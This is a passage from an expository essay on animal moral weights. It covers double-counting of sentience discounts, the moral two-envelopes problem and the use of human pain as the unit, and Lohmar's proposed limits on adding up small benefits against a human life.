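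The same risk arises for views like Kagan's. If an animal's inability to think about its future gives it both a smaller welfare range and a lower moral status, that inability reduces its moral weight twice. Kagan can say he intends this, but he needs to explain why the second reduction is fair when the first already accounts for what the animal loses.

People can also make this mistake when reading Rethink Priorities' published figures, which already include the probability that each animal is sentient. A reader who multiplies the 3.1% figure for shrimp by their own 20% estimate that shrimp feel anything has discounted twice for the same doubt.

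### The two-envelopes problem

Even someone who makes neither mistake can get contradictory answers. Suppose that a chicken's pain is equally likely to be as bad as a human's or a hundredth as bad. If we set the human's pain at 1, the chicken's is either 1 or 0.01, and the average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

If we set the chicken's pain at 1 instead, the human's is either 1 or 100, and the average is

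0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5

So the chicken's pain now gets a weight of 1/50.5, or about 0.02. If a bystander can relieve either ten chickens or one human, the first calculation favours the chickens by about five to one and the second favours the human by about the same ratio, even though both use the same possibilities and odds.

The moral two envelopes problem gets its name from a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and you pick one without looking. The other seems equally likely to contain half or twice your amount, which averages 1.25 times your amount, so it seems you should switch. But the same reasoning would apply if you had picked the other envelope. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains the error using envelopes of $10 and $20. If you hold the $20, switching loses $10, and if you hold the $10,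 switching gains $10. The mistake was to treat "your amount" as a fixed unit when it stood for $20 in one case and $10 in the other.

Tomasik's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, applies the puzzle to animals and distinguishes uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about morality. If we know what makes a pain bad and are unsure only how much of it chickens have, we can average the possibilities on one scale. But if we are unsure whether a chicken's pain *deserves* the same weight as a human's or a hundredth of it, the two moral views have no common scale. We could multiply every number in either view by 1,000 without changing which action is best under that view, but the average of the two views would change considerably.

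We can therefore average over *s* in the formula, but averaging over *w* requires an arbitrary choice of scale. To handle moral uncertainty, Tomasik instead imagines a parliament in which one faction gives chickens equal weight, another gives them a hundredth, and they bargain over how to divide his resources. This avoids an arbitrary average, but the factions still need rules for bargaining.

### Fixing the unit by human experience

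Shiller argues that Rethink Priorities avoids the problem by always setting the human range at 1. We know from experience how bad human pain is, and we are trying to find out how other animals' pain compares with it. Learning the true ratio between human and chicken suffering should therefore change only our estimate of the chicken's pain, and shouldn't make a migraine feel any better or worse.

St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, makes a similar argument with water. When people discovered that ice was water, they learned that the world contained more water than they had thought, but the water in their cups mattered as much as before. Likewise, if chickens turn out to suffer as we do, there is more suffering in the world than we thought, and ours is as bad as before. St. Jules adds that the chicken unit fails if there is any chance that chickens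 feel nothing, since we would have to divide by zero.

In this example, using humans as the unit gives chickens about 25 times as much weight as using chickens as the unit would. Humans are only the standard of measurement here, so this choice doesn't put them first, though it may seem self-centred.

Aliens could use their own pain as the unit too, and this is the basis of the main objection. In the comments on Shiller's post, one reader imagines a human and an alien who have each lost a companion in space and can rescue only one of the two. For simplicity, both believe that importance is proportional to the number of neurons. Each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other species has ten times as many neurons as its own, a 50% chance that it has the same number, and a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many. The average is

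0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 3.025

So the human and the alien each want to save the other. The reader thinks both must be wrong, because their situations are exactly alike. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, adds that a person who had forgotten what every experience was like could have no reason to favour either species, but that feeling anything again would predictably lead her to favour the aliens.

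Shiller grants that this is "a bit weird", but replies that the human and the alien have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience. He also points out that learning how bad your own pain is should affect the odds. Suppose that a certain injury could cause either 1 or 2 units of pain in each species. If you learn that it causes 2 in humans, you can no longer think that it might be twice as bad for the alien. You would favour the alien whatever you learned only if you had thought from the start that aliens might feel more than humans can, and then it isn't strange to favour them. (There is a further possibility, which involves giving every level of pain a probability of zero, but that causes problems of its own.)

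This is a good answer to Finnveden, but it also shows that choosing a unit isn't enough. The odds must still seem right after we account for our own experience, and we can't tell from feeling a migraine whether it is a strong pain by alien standards. If we know nothing that distinguishes the two species, we should treat them alike. We do have evidence that distinguishes chickens from humans, and someone who considers it and still thinks the two possibilities equally likely should use 0.505.

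The argument for the human unit also assumes that there is a fact about how badly the chicken suffers. If Papineau is right that our concept of pain is vague, some of our uncertainty about strange minds is uncertainty about what to care about, which the human unit can't remove.

### Limits on adding small harms

Perhaps we shouldn't add up everything. Many people think that we should save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, considers whether a similar limit would protect humans from being outweighed by insects. The argument is roughly:

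1. Some species have welfare ranges that are tiny compared with ours.
2. So the most we could do for one of their members is tiny compared with saving a human life.
3. No number of tiny benefits can outweigh one benefit that is vastly larger.
4. So no number of these animals can outweigh a human life.

Lohmar accepts, for the sake of argument, that headaches can't outweigh a life, but rejects the third step. He imagines a species whose members live so long, or feel so intensely, that our whole welfare range is tiny compared with theirs. By the same reasoning, we should save one of them and let any number of humans die. If saving one of them did a million times as much good as saving one human, then saving a billion humans would do a thousand times as much good as saving that one member. Under the third step, we should still save the one.

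Lohmar finds it suspiciously convenient to reply that human lives are large enough to count but insect lives aren't, since the other species would presumably set the threshold just above us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argue that if our sophisticated minds give us priority over ants, a future AI system with a more sophisticated mind might have priority over us.

Lohmar also appeals to fairness. Anyone with money to spare can nearly always give it to a charity that saves human lives, so if a human life always came first, we would never help these animals, however cheaply we could do it. We arguably shouldn't even spend a minute letting a trapped bee out of the room, because enough saved minutes could help a person. He also argues from empathy that an animal's greatest joy may be slight by our standards but is still the best thing in that animal's life.

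He therefore proposes that a benefit is large enough to compete with another if it passes either of two tests. The absolute test compares the sizes of the benefits. The relative test compares them after dividing each by the most its recipient could ever gain.

| Many small benefits | One large benefit | Absolute test | Relative test | Can the many outweigh the one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curing human headaches | Saving a human life | fails | fails | no |
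| Curing human headaches | Saving a bee's life | passes | fails | yes |
| Saving bees' lives | Saving a human life | fails | passes | yes |
| Saving human lives | Saving a life in the high-welfare species | fails | passes | yes |

The relative test allows bees' lives to be weighed against a human life without treating them as equally important. It may still take an enormous number of bees' lives to outweigh one human life. Both tests exclude an insect's mild discomfort when a human life is at stake, which reduces the insect total. But an insect's death or worst agony can pass the relative test, so the most serious part of the insect problem remains.

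The proposal has its own problem, because it can rank outcomes in a circle. Suppose a million headaches outweigh one bee's life, and a million bees' lives outweigh one human life. A trillion headaches should then outweigh a million bees' lives, and so outweigh the human life. But under the proposal's tests, no number of headaches can outweigh a human life. Lohmar could answer that what counts depends on which benefits compete in a given choice. He presents the proposal as tentative.

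A limit on adding can protect animals as well as humans. Suppose a farm keeps a pig in misery for months so that a million people can have slightly tastier bacon. A utilitarian who adds everything up has to ask whether a million small pleasures outweigh the pig's suffering. If the pig can suffer even half as intensely as we can, sparing it months of misery is vastly more important than giving one person tastier bacon. Each person's pleasure would fail both of Lohmar's tests, so no number of these pleasures could justify the pig's suffering.
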